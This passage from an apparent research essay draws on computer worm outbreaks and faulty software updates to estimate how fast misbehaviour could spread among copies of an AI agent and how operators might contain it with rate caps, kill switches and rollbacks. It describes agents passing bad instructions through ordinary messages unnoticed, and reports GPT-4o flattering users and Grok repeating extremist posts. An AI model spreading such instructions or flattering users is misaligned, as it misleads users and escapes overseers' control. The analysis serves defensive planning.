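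Operators responded only after this unplanned slowdown, by blocking port 1434. A port number tells the receiving machine which program a packet is meant for, and programs used this one to ask SQL Server how to reach a particular database. Many sites began blocking it within an hour, but the scanning rate had peaked long before then, and the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could. The filters relieved the congested networks but, as Moore and colleagues stress, did not limit the number of infections.

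At 07:11 UTC, about 100 minutes after Slammer began spreading, a network administrator posted *MS SQL WORM IS DESTROYING INTERNET BLOCK PORT 1434!* (Bacarella, 2003) to a security mailing list. The administrator described heavy packet loss, asked everyone with access to a router to block the port, and added that the information might be wrong. Two and a half hours later, *Re* (Herbert, 2003), a reply on the same list, passed on reports that routers were locking up and that a major backbone network had temporarily lost most of its connections to other networks. Private security groups had identified the traffic almost immediately and also recommended blocking the port, according to *Slammer* (APNIC, 2023), a retrospective by the network operator John Kristoff on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry. The disruption still lasted many hours, until enough networks had blocked it. Kristoff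 was the most senior operator at a university whose internet connection the worm had saturated, but he slept through the night because no one woke him.

Slammer was about as easy to filter as a worm could be. Its packets were easy to recognize, and blocking the port it used interrupted little legitimate traffic. If Slammer had used the port for ordinary web pages, a filter might have done more damage than the worm. A company that finds infectious messages on the channel its agents use to coordinate would face this harder problem, because blocking the channel would also interrupt the agents' legitimate work.

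Owners could have protected their servers six months before Slammer. Microsoft (2002) released a patch on July 24, 2002, and recommended blocking port 1434 where feasible, which operators rushed to do in January. Microsoft had not patched all of its own servers either. A company spokesman conceded that administrators "didn't get around to it when they should have", according to InformationWeek's *Microsoft Was Vulnerable To Worm 2* (2003). Security expert Bruce Schneier told the same reporters that administrators faced several patches a week, and that SQL Server patches were hard to install and could make the program fail. As with Code Red, some owners may not have known they were running the vulnerable software.

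### Witty and the small population

Slammer's victims were much rarer than Code Red's, at about one internet address in 57,000. Moore and colleagues warned that fast scanning now put even smaller groups of machines at risk, and estimated that a similar worm could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Their warning proved correct fourteen months after Slammer, when a worm called Witty spread quickly through a smaller group.

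Witty attacked firewall and intrusion-detection products from one company, Internet Security Systems. The company announced a flaw in them on March 18, 2004, and offered corrected versions. The worm appeared the next day. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that it infected at most 12,000 machines. The owners had installed security software, so they were presumably more careful than most, but they had only about a day to update it.

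Witty also had a head start. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for random scanning to have found that quickly. The attacker must either have had a list of targets or already controlled those machines. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (2005), Kumar, Paxson and Weaver reconstructed the worm's random number sequences from recorded packets and traced the early group to a single US military site. Those machines had run the worm's normal code from the beginning, so a prepared list is the more likely explanation.

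Shannon and Moore report that Witty took about 45 minutes to infect almost all the machines it could reach. Kumar and colleagues give 75 minutes, but that is also the length of the recordings they analyzed. They also found that a flaw in how the worm chose addresses kept it from ever trying about 10 percent of them, so roughly the same share of vulnerable machines escaped infection.

The shorter time agrees with the formula. At the height of the spread, infected machines sent an average of 970 packets per second. With 12,000 vulnerable machines, that gives a doubling time of a little over four minutes. Starting from the 160 machines infected after half a minute, a logistic outbreak would reach 90 percent in about 40 minutes. From a single machine it would have taken about 70, so the initial group saved the attacker half an hour. (The average over the whole outbreak was only 357 packets per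 second, which would make the spread much too slow to fit.)

| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per infected machine per second | about 6 | about 4,000 | about 970 at the height of the spread |
| Machines infected | about 359,000 | at least 75,000 | at most 12,000 |
| Addresses per vulnerable machine | 12,000 | 57,000 | 358,000 |
| Doubling time from the formula | 23 minutes | 10 seconds | 4 minutes |
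| Observed spread | under 14 hours | over 90% within 10 minutes | nearly all in about 45 minutes |
| Patch available beforehand | over three weeks | six months | one day |

A worm's growth rate depends on the number of targets multiplied by the scanning rate, so Witty could spread quickly among only 12,000 machines by scanning about 160 times faster than Code Red. At Code Red's speed, an outbreak among those machines would have doubled only every eleven and a half hours, which would have left them fairly safe. A company with a few thousand copies of an unusual agent should not count on rarity to protect them, particularly if the copies can contact each other directly without having to search.

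Witty also destroyed its own hosts. It repeatedly overwrote random parts of the disk until the machine crashed, and after twelve hours half of the infected machines had stopped transmitting. Shannon and Moore attribute this mainly to the crashes and partly to filtering and cleanup. These losses came much too late to stop the outbreak. If machines had dropped out at a constant rate, that rate would have been about 0.06 per hour, compared with a growth rate of nearly 10 per hour.

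### Half a second as a theoretical limit

Both worms still wasted nearly all their packets on addresses with nothing they could infect. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) calculates what would happen without that waste. A flash worm is a hypothetical worm whose author already has a list of the vulnerable machines and has planned how the worm's copies will divide up the list.

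The simulations assumed a million vulnerable machines, an accurate list, a launch machine able to send 750 megabits per second, and helpers as fast as the top 5 percent of machines infected by Witty. The researchers took packet travel times across the internet from February 2004 measurements, which averaged 103 milliseconds one way. Across 100 simulated outbreaks, the worm reached 95 percent of the machines in 510 milliseconds and 99 percent in 1.2 seconds. A version that had to open a connection to each victim took 1.3 seconds to reach 95 percent. In 2002, three of the same researchers had estimated that spreading through a population of this size would take just under 30 seconds.

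No known outbreak has come close to the half-second result. The main obstacle is that the list of vulnerable machines goes out of date as owners patch machines, change their settings and take them offline. The worm never reaches a vulnerable machine missing from the list, and if a machine meant to pass the worm on is immune, the machines assigned to it may stay clean as well. Witty's prepared list seems to have covered little more than a hundred machines at one site. Nicol (2006) points out in *Top speed of flash worms revisited* that the half-second result also depends on finding and using machines with very fast connections.

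Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Kristoff notes that worms released just to spread have become much less common, since most attackers now want something else, such as money. In 2004, Windows also began to ship with its firewall switched on, which over time greatly reduced the number of machines open to this kind of attack.

### From packets to agents

An infected machine sent a Slammer packet every quarter of a millisecond on average. An agent has to read a message, reason about it and use a tool before it can pass anything on, which takes seconds at best and often minutes. By this measure, agents look thousands of times slower.

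The relevant measure is the time needed to find a victim, not the time per packet. With one vulnerable machine in every 57,000 addresses, a machine infected with Slammer needed about 14 seconds to find a victim. An agent could match that pace with far fewer attempts, because agents that work together usually know how to reach each other. They start with something like the accurate list of targets that a flash worm's author would have to compile. Instant messaging may be the closest precedent. Staniford and colleagues cite rough estimates by Hindocha and Chien that a worm following people's contact lists could reach 500,000 machines in 6 to 157 seconds.

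Let τ be the time an agent takes to read a message and act on it, and k the number of other copies it then contacts, so that c = k/τ. If nearly all those copies are susceptible and still clean, the infected number grows by a factor of 1 + kq in each round, where q is the adoption probability. The doubling time is then

τ · ln 2 / ln(1 + kq).

If each misbehaving agent takes a minute per round and messages two others, each with a 50 percent chance of going along, the number of misbehaving agents doubles every minute. If it instead posts to a channel that 20 copies read, with the same chance of each going along, the doubling time falls to 17 seconds, twice Slammer's. With two contacts and a 5 percent chance, the doubling time is about seven minutes. The number of copies that read each message and their likelihood of acting on it can therefore matter as much as how quickly an agent completes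 a round.

For 10,000 susceptible copies, with one infected at the start and no removal, an operator would have roughly this much time:

| Doubling time | Until 100 copies are infected | Until 5,000 copies are infected |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | under 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 minute | 7 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 67 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 6.7 hours | 13 hours |

Operators who take an hour to act, as many did with Slammer, can hold an outbreak to 100 copies only if the number of copies doubles no faster than about every nine minutes. If they act after 100 minutes, when Bacarella's warning went out, each doubling must take at least 15 minutes. Blaster, another worm of that period, spread slowly enough that people took significant countermeasures before it peaked, according to *Emulating sequential scanning worms on the DETER testbed*.

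Assuming that an operator could respond within an hour may be optimistic for agents. People noticed Slammer because it brought networks down. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days. If agents passed on a bad instruction in ordinary work messages, the number affected could double every ten minutes without overloading anything, and the operator's hour would begin only once somebody noticed.

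Limits set in advance slow an outbreak even if nobody has noticed it. After Slammer, Kristoff arranged for his university's network to accept only 10 megabits per second of outbound UDP traffic from each 100-megabit connection, reasoning that hardly any legitimate program needed more. An infected machine could then send at most a tenth as much, and its traffic hitting the limit made it easy to spot. An operator of AI agents could similarly cap the messages each agent sends. If each copy sent six messages per hour, and each message was read by one other copy that acted on it half the time, the number of misbehaving copies would double about every 14 minutes and reach around 20 in the first hour.

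## Conficker, WannaCry and the npm worm: outbreaks checked from a central point

Nobody could stop Code Red, Slammer or Witty from one place, but in three later outbreaks defenders found a central point where they could interfere. Machines infected with Conficker looked for instructions at certain domain names, WannaCry checked a single web address, and the npm worm Shai-Hulud spread through one software registry. A company that runs every copy of its agent on its own servers also has a central point, and these outbreaks give some idea of how useful that is.

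### Conficker and the daily list of domain names

Conficker appeared in late 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. A third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). The worm scanned the internet for vulnerable machines, as Code Red had. An update on December 29 also let it spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords, so the patch alone no longer protected a machine. Estimates of its size varied widely, but all ran to millions of computers, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology by a security specialist at ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names.

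The infected machines formed a botnet, a network that an attacker can control remotely. Conficker's creators avoided the kind of fixed address that had made Code Red's flood easy to sidestep. Every day, each infected machine calculated the same new list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them. The creators could calculate the list too, and needed to register only one of the names to send new instructions. Defenders who had worked out the formula had to control all 250 names each day to block those instructions.

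Registering the names was expensive, and stopping was risky. The security company FireEye had been registering names in the same way to suppress another botnet, Srizbi, but stopped in November 2008 as the costs mounted. Srizbi was sending spam again a day later, according to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*. For Conficker, a company called Support Intelligence began registering 500 names a day at its own expense, and on January 28, 2009, it asked ICANN for financial relief. On February 3, ICANN met with Microsoft, the FBI and the companies that run .com, .org and other domain endings, and these registries began blocking the names themselves. The coalition became known as the Conficker Working Group.

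The worm's creators responded within weeks. On February 20 Microsoft received reports of a new version that chose from more than 50,000 domain names a day across 110 domain endings. The group now needed help from registries around the world, and some national registries refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello concludes that blocking names does not scale, because attackers can lengthen the list far more easily than defenders can cover it. The new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. In March, two small mistakes by the group allowed the creators to move part of the botnet to this version. In April those machines began to offer a fake antivirus program, which nearly a million people bought.

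The group kept most of the botnet out of its authors' hands. But infected machines looked for new victims without instructions, so blocking the domains did not change β, s or γ. The defenders couldn't use the domains to clean machines either, since Conficker accepted only code that carried its authors' cryptographic signature. They could only log the machines that called in, using servers at the registered names (a "sinkhole"). In its own review, the group called denying the author control its biggest success and not getting infected computers cleaned its biggest failure, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*.

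### Six years of slow cleanup

Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole logs to track the botnet from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted distinct addresses per hour to avoid the overcounting seen with Code Red, and divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers so that they could compare 62 countries. The curves had similar shapes everywhere, with fast growth, a plateau and then a long decline. The peaks clustered around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the registries began blocking the domains.

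The researchers described each country's curve with two pieces joined at the peak, which comes at time t_P:

n(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) before the peak

n(t) = H·e^(−d(t − t_P)) after it.

The first piece of the curve is logistic, with growth rate r, ceiling K and midpoint t₀. In the second piece, the number of infected machines falls from its peak H by a constant percentage each week. The researchers tried the SIR model but decided against it because it assumes constant rates, which is hard to believe over six years, and rules out reinfection, which was a major problem for some companies. For some countries, quite different values of the infection rate β and recovery rate γ also fit the data equally well. The two-piece curve does not explain why infections rose or fell, but it fit every country closely.

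The median value of d, the rate of decline, was 0.009 per week, or 37 percent a year. At that rate, a botnet halves in size in about 77 weeks. Infections fell by about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 percent in the fastest. Almost a million machines were still infected after six years.

The decay rate d measures how far removal outpaced new infection, so it is lower than the removal rate γ whenever the worm is still spreading. In the SIR equations, d is γ − βx, where x is the fraction of machines that are susceptible and still clean. Owners may have cleaned many more than 0.9 percent of the machines each week while the worm reinfected some of them. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their computers.

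By late 2011, governments and industry groups in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had set up national programs to speed up the cleanup. The programs passed lists of infected machines to internet providers and, in many cases, helped customers remove the infection. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of these programs on the growth, peak or decline of infections. A test comparing decay rates in countries with and without a program gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. With so few programs, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the center running Germany's program said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the center opened.

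The coalition's success may have slowed the cleanup. Providers had to pay to contact customers, and some may have seen little point in doing so for a botnet that no longer received commands. The researchers thought this was a mistake, because a machine open to Conficker is open to other attacks. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more recent and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. The overlap was 6 percent when the researchers compared the lists day by day.

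Differences between countries had more to do with ordinary computer habits. Unlicensed software and the level of technological development together accounted for 78 percent of the variation in peak infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version. At the same level of development, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with little. One likely reason is that people with pirated copies of Windows often switch off automatic updates. In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the number of people using Windows XP and Vista, so infected users seem to have been slower than average to replace their computers.

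### WannaCry and an unregistered web address

WannaCry, which spread in May 2017, encrypted the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom. It used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before the outbreak. WannaCry infected some 230,000 machines in about seven hours, according to Halstead and Righetti (2026). Their report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, uses past worms to judge how much harm AI-assisted ones could do.

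Halstead and Righetti put the doubling time at about 1.2 hours. That rate can't describe the whole outbreak if it began with a single machine, because seven hours at that pace would produce only 57 infections. To reach 230,000 from one machine, infections would have had to double every 24 minutes, about as fast as Code Red. Perhaps the early growth was faster, or the attackers started with thousands of machines.

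Before encrypting files, WannaCry checked a gibberish web address and went ahead only if it didn't lead to a live page. Nobody had registered the address until about seven hours into the attack, when the security researcher Marcus Hutchins did so for a small fee. The damage then slowed dramatically. It is unclear why the worm included this check. Its creators may have wanted some control over the spread, and Hutchins has pointed to signs that the worm escaped before it was finished.

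The switch did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it did not patch vulnerable machines. It also failed wherever a machine could not reach the address. Some firewalls and internet providers blocked the address, presumably because it looked malicious, which exposed the machines behind them. The security company Kryptos Logic claims that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections, but this figure includes reinfections, so the number of machines protected is smaller.

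A month later, NotPetya used the same leaked code but had no such switch, so registering a domain could not stop it. It entered companies through a tampered update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and then spread through their networks. About three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, where an official claimed the worm had wiped 10 percent of all computers. It also reached the shipping company Maersk, which had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation. One of Maersk's backup servers, in Ghana, escaped only because a blackout had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

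Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, which would plausibly make them the most damaging cyberattacks ever. Both figures are rough. The NotPetya figure rests mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added the losses reported by eight companies to the lost revenue of firms that did business with them, for a total of $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. The study left out Ukrainian companies and all governments, but may also have counted sales that merely moved to competitors. A separate calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost national income, gives only $2.6 billion. The WannaCry figure extrapolates from losses in English hospitals. If each WannaCry infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would be about $4 billion.

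They also estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. Their methods for getting there disagree widely:

- Suppose WannaCry had kept doubling every 1.2 hours without a switch, on machines with no patch. Eight more hours would have brought 24 million infections and $210 billion in damage, and thirteen hours nearly $4 trillion. The researchers consider the upper figures too high, because defenders would have reacted, growth would have slowed as targets ran out, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail.
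- If NotPetya had destroyed 5 percent of the world's computers, as an official said it did in Ukraine, the report puts the replacement cost at $25 billion. (Its own inputs, 100 million computers at $500 each, actually come to $50 billion.)
- Scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's, for a similar worm spread by email, range from $85 billion to $193 billion.

For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to roughly $150 billion, because Windows and the tools that detect attacks have improved since 2017.

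### The npm worm

npm is the largest registry of code written in JavaScript, and GitHub runs it. Developers publish packages there, which are ready-made pieces of code, and other developers install them, often along with many further packages that these depend on. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread through the registry.

The npm worm could spread without exploiting a software flaw. When a developer installed an infected package, a script ran automatically and searched the computer for credentials, including tokens, the long passwords that let programs log in. The worm could then use a stolen npm token to publish infected versions of the packages that the developer maintained, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Anyone who installed those versions could become the next victim.

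Here it makes sense to count infected publishing accounts rather than machines. Suppose that the infected packages from one account reach m other developers per hour who have a usable publishing token on their computers, and that the registry removes the packages after T hours on average. Each infected account then leads to

R0 = mT

others. If m is 0.5, the registry has to remove infected packages within two hours on average to keep the outbreak from growing. This assumes that the worm uses each token at once and that removal ends the matter, and neither assumption turned out to be safe.

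On September 14, GitHub learned of the attack, which investigators traced to one package maintainer's account, according to The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after ‘Shai-Hulud’ supply chain compromise*. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that carried the worm's known markers, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. This ended the first wave, but a second version that was harder to detect appeared on November 21. It used more than 350 maintainers' accounts, BeyondMachines reports, and within a day of its discovery it had exposed stolen data in over 26,000 GitHub repositories, according to CyberScoop.

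The waves became frequent in 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links several of them to a group called TeamPCP. The source code of one version became public on May 12, so anyone could start a wave. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described this kind of attack as ordinary.

| Wave | Packages | Infected versions | Known starting point or accounts used |
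|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 195 | over 500 | one maintainer's account |
| November 2025 | 754 by November 26 | 1,700 | over 350 accounts used |
| April 29, 2026 | 4 | 4 | unclear |
| May 11, 2026 | 169 by the end of the day | 373 | one project's automated release process |
| May 19, 2026 | 323 in about an hour | 639 | one maintainer's account |
| June 1, 2026 | at least 32 | unclear | one Red Hat employee's account |
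| August 2026 ("ChainDrop") | over 400, or at least 868 | 1,381 by the higher count | several unrelated publishers affected |

The September figures come from Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. GitHub and CISA reported more than 500 packages, probably because they were counting versions. The November count comes from Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* (2025), and the April to June figures come from Unit 42. The lower August figure is from Microsoft and the higher one is from the security company Aikido, as quoted in TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

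These counts are a poor measure of contagion. All 323 packages on May 19 came through one account, so the number mostly reflects how many packages that account could publish. November's 754 packages, spread over more than 350 accounts, are much better evidence of a worm moving from developer to developer. On May 11 the attackers infected 42 packages in the first six minutes, and the worm brought the total to 169 by the end of the day, a fourfold increase. Download figures can mislead as well. The packages hit in August had more than two billion monthly installs (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*), but most of those would have been of clean versions.

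### What removal and revocation left behind

Removing a package from npm stops new downloads but doesn't affect copies that developers already have. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that six days into the November outbreak, tens of new repositories of stolen data were still appearing each day, and that on December 1 more than 200 appeared in about twelve hours. Wiz's later *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* traced over 90 percent of these late infections to one add-on for code editors. The add-on's registry had withdrawn the infected version, 1.0.1, on November 26 and gone back to 1.0.0. Code editors that already had 1.0.1 kept it because there was no newer version to install.

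Stolen tokens were a larger problem, because they work until they expire or somebody revokes them. CISA had told organizations in September to replace all developer credentials immediately. Yet on December 1, more than 60 percent of the npm tokens exposed in the November wave were still valid, according to Wiz research summarized in Particle.news' *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Exposes 400,000 Developer Secrets Across NPM and GitHub*. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that an attacker can also hold tokens back and start a new wave weeks or months later. In the equations, a token held back is an infection nobody can see or count that can restart an outbreak after the number of infected packages has fallen to zero.

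Revoking stolen tokens became dangerous in May 2026. The May 11 version of the worm left a background program on the victim's computer that checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner had revoked it, the program deleted the owner's files. Owners therefore had to find and remove the program before revoking the token, and the attacker could keep using the token in the meantime. The infected Tensorlake package of October 2026 carried a similar trap, according to *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026).

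The May 11 wave also showed that an attacker can start without a stolen token. The attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a popular set of web development packages, and used it to publish infected packages with valid certificates of origin. The certificates correctly identified the process that built the packages, but could not show that an attacker had tampered with that process.

GitHub has since changed how packages spread. Maintainers can now require a person to approve each release, so that a stolen token alone is not enough to publish one. The next major version of npm's installation tool stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the developer allows it. Since July 2026, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates has waited until a new release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. If the registry removes an infected release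 within those three days, projects that rely on the tool never receive it, which lowers m in the formula above.

It is too early to say how well these measures work. ChainDrop spread in August, after GitHub had announced all of them, but some are optional and developers may not have adopted the others yet. Recognizing known malware has not been reliable. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that four new npm releases in September 2026 contained a version of the worm that researchers had already documented but had not seen for 111 days.

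### Which central point a hosted agent resembles

| | Conficker | WannaCry | npm worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central point | domain names, 250 a day and later 50,000 | one web address | one package registry |
| Who controlled it | over 100 registries, coordinated by volunteers | nobody, until a researcher registered it | GitHub |
| Time until defenders used it | about three months | about seven hours | days, in November 2025 |
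| What it stopped | most commands from the authors | most further encryption | new downloads of infected packages |
| What remained | millions of infected machines, almost a million of them after six years | encrypted files and unpatched machines | installed copies, stolen tokens and public source code |

An agent hosted by its developer is most like the npm registry, because one company can act for everyone without persuading a hundred others. The developer also has more control than GitHub did, because it runs the copies. GitHub could delete an infected package but couldn't reach the computers that had installed it. The developer can stop every copy of its agent and restart them all with a new prompt, and no defender in these outbreaks had a comparable ability.

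As with the npm outbreaks, some hazards could remain after the company shuts down every copy of a misbehaving agent. A password the agent saved in a log file would still be there, and so would an infectious note in a shared folder. If outsiders run the model on their own servers, the developer is more like the Conficker Working Group, which could publish a removal tool but couldn't make anyone use it.

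The company might also build a deliberate version of WannaCry's switch. WannaCry kept encrypting files when it could not reach the web address. A switch for agents would be safer if each copy stopped unless it had recently received permission to continue, although an ordinary network fault would then halt healthy copies as well.

A company might delay using any such switch because of the disruption it could cause. Registering WannaCry's address was cheap and interrupted no legitimate service, and GitHub could delete infected versions of a package while leaving the clean ones online. But a company that can't tell the infected copies of its agent from the healthy ones would have to stop them all, cutting off service to every customer. If the infection doubled every 24 minutes, the number of infected copies would grow more than fivefold while the company spent an hour deciding.

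## Faulty updates that reach every copy at once

A company that can repair every copy of its agent with one change can also break them all that way. NotPetya's creators tampered with an update on purpose, but an ordinary mistake in an update can also reach every copy.

### Why R0 does not apply

In the earlier refund example, copies picked up a badly worded prompt at a steady rate. Adding repairs to that equation gives

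df/dt = u(s − f) − vf.

As before, f is the faulty fraction, s the vulnerable share and u the rollout rate. The rollback rate, v, is the fraction of faulty copies restored per hour. The developer controls u through the release schedule and can set it to zero by withdrawing the update. After that, f decays as e^(−vt), where t is time in hours.

A faulty copy doesn't make any other copy faulty, so R0 has no meaning here, and there is no threshold below which the problem dies out. Fast repairs can't end it either while the update is still going out. With u and v both constant, the faulty fraction settles at

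f* = us/(u + v),

which is above zero however large v is. If u is 1 per hour and v is 9, a tenth of the vulnerable copies are faulty at any moment. A worm whose victims recovered nine times as fast as it could infect new ones would die out.

The developer therefore has to withdraw the update and restore the copies that already have it. In the best-documented case outside AI, withdrawing the update took 78 minutes, and restoring the affected systems took days.

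### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new methods of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company released an update that made Windows crash. It withdrew the update at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

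On average, the update affected about 109,000 machines a minute. Slammer, the fastest worm described above, infected about 75,000 in its first half hour. Machines that were offline for the whole 78 minutes were not affected.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. One component of the software was designed for 21 inputs, but the code that fed it supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every earlier update accepted any value for the 21st input. The July 19 update was the first to check that input for a specific value. The software tried to read an entry that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program had let the update through because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

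CrowdStrike says it released the new updates partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked. But none of those four had used the faulty part of the code, so their success was no evidence that this part worked.

The company released new versions of the software itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates about attack methods did not go through these stages because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats.

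Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but many that had crashed could not stay running long enough to download the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommends restarting these machines, preferably on a wired connection, to give them a chance to download it before crashing again. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, and might need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on July 22.

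By the evening of July 24, more than 97 percent of the usual number of Windows installations were online. The figure reached about 99 percent on July 29, which is within the normal weekly variation. Reaching that level took almost eleven days, about 200 times as long as the file had been live. These percentages include installations that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had been repaired was lower.

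### Updates that change how an AI model behaves

A crashed computer is obvious to its owner, but a model can keep answering after an update has made its answers worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that was overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

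OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had recognized the fault. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not say how many people were affected, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users.

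Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler in July 2025. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally restored old instructions. One was to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so it repeated the extremist views in those posts. Staff noticed the next morning, and xAI switched the bot off after the change had been live for 16 hours.

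The Grok update combined a common cause with something closer to contagion. It raised q, the chance that a copy adopts what it reads, for every copy at once, and copies then adopted content from users' posts. The problem may have existed for longer than the 16 hours. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

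Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. They came from the systems that run the models, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes each one:

- From August 5, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much worse. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31.
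- From August 25, a wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a flaw in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. An older workaround had been hiding the flaw, and Anthropic removed it because engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

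About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A fault that affects a small share of requests can still reach many users. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server, someone who makes 100 independent requests has a 55 percent chance of being affected at least once. Here the requests were not independent, because a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to be sent back to it. The fault therefore reached fewer people than it would have if requests were independent, but the people it reached got more bad answers.

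Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces further trouble with Claude Code in 2026 to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, and users found it less capable. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the agent to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. In later testing, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop in performance.

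| Change | Share affected | Developer recognized the fault | Time until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 24, 2025 | presumably everyone using the model in ChatGPT | after about 3 days | about 5 days |
| Grok, July 7, 2025 | not published | the next morning | 16 hours, by switching the bot off |
| Claude, wrong servers, August 5, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | late August at the earliest | 30 days until the first fix |
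| Claude, stray characters, August 25, 2025 | not published | by September 2 | about 2 days for Opus 4.1, 8 days for Sonnet 4 |
| Claude, compiler flaw, late August 2025 | not published | by September 4 | about 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 days for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning, March 4, 2026 | most users, who kept the default | complaints began soon after release | 34 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning, March 26, 2026 | sessions left idle for over an hour | after more than a week | 15 days |
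| Claude Code, word limits, April 16, 2026 | not published | within 4 days | 4 days |

Opus 4.1's quality was degraded for 56.5 hours, according to an Anthropic status notice that Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

Faults that stop a service altogether tend to end much sooner. On July 25, 2026, a configuration update interrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex for some users, in two periods of 51 and 34 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026). Most of the difference probably comes from the time it takes to notice and identify the fault. In both years, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing early complaints from the usual variation in user feedback, and because its faults overlapped, the reports did not point to a single cause.

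### Releasing an update in stages

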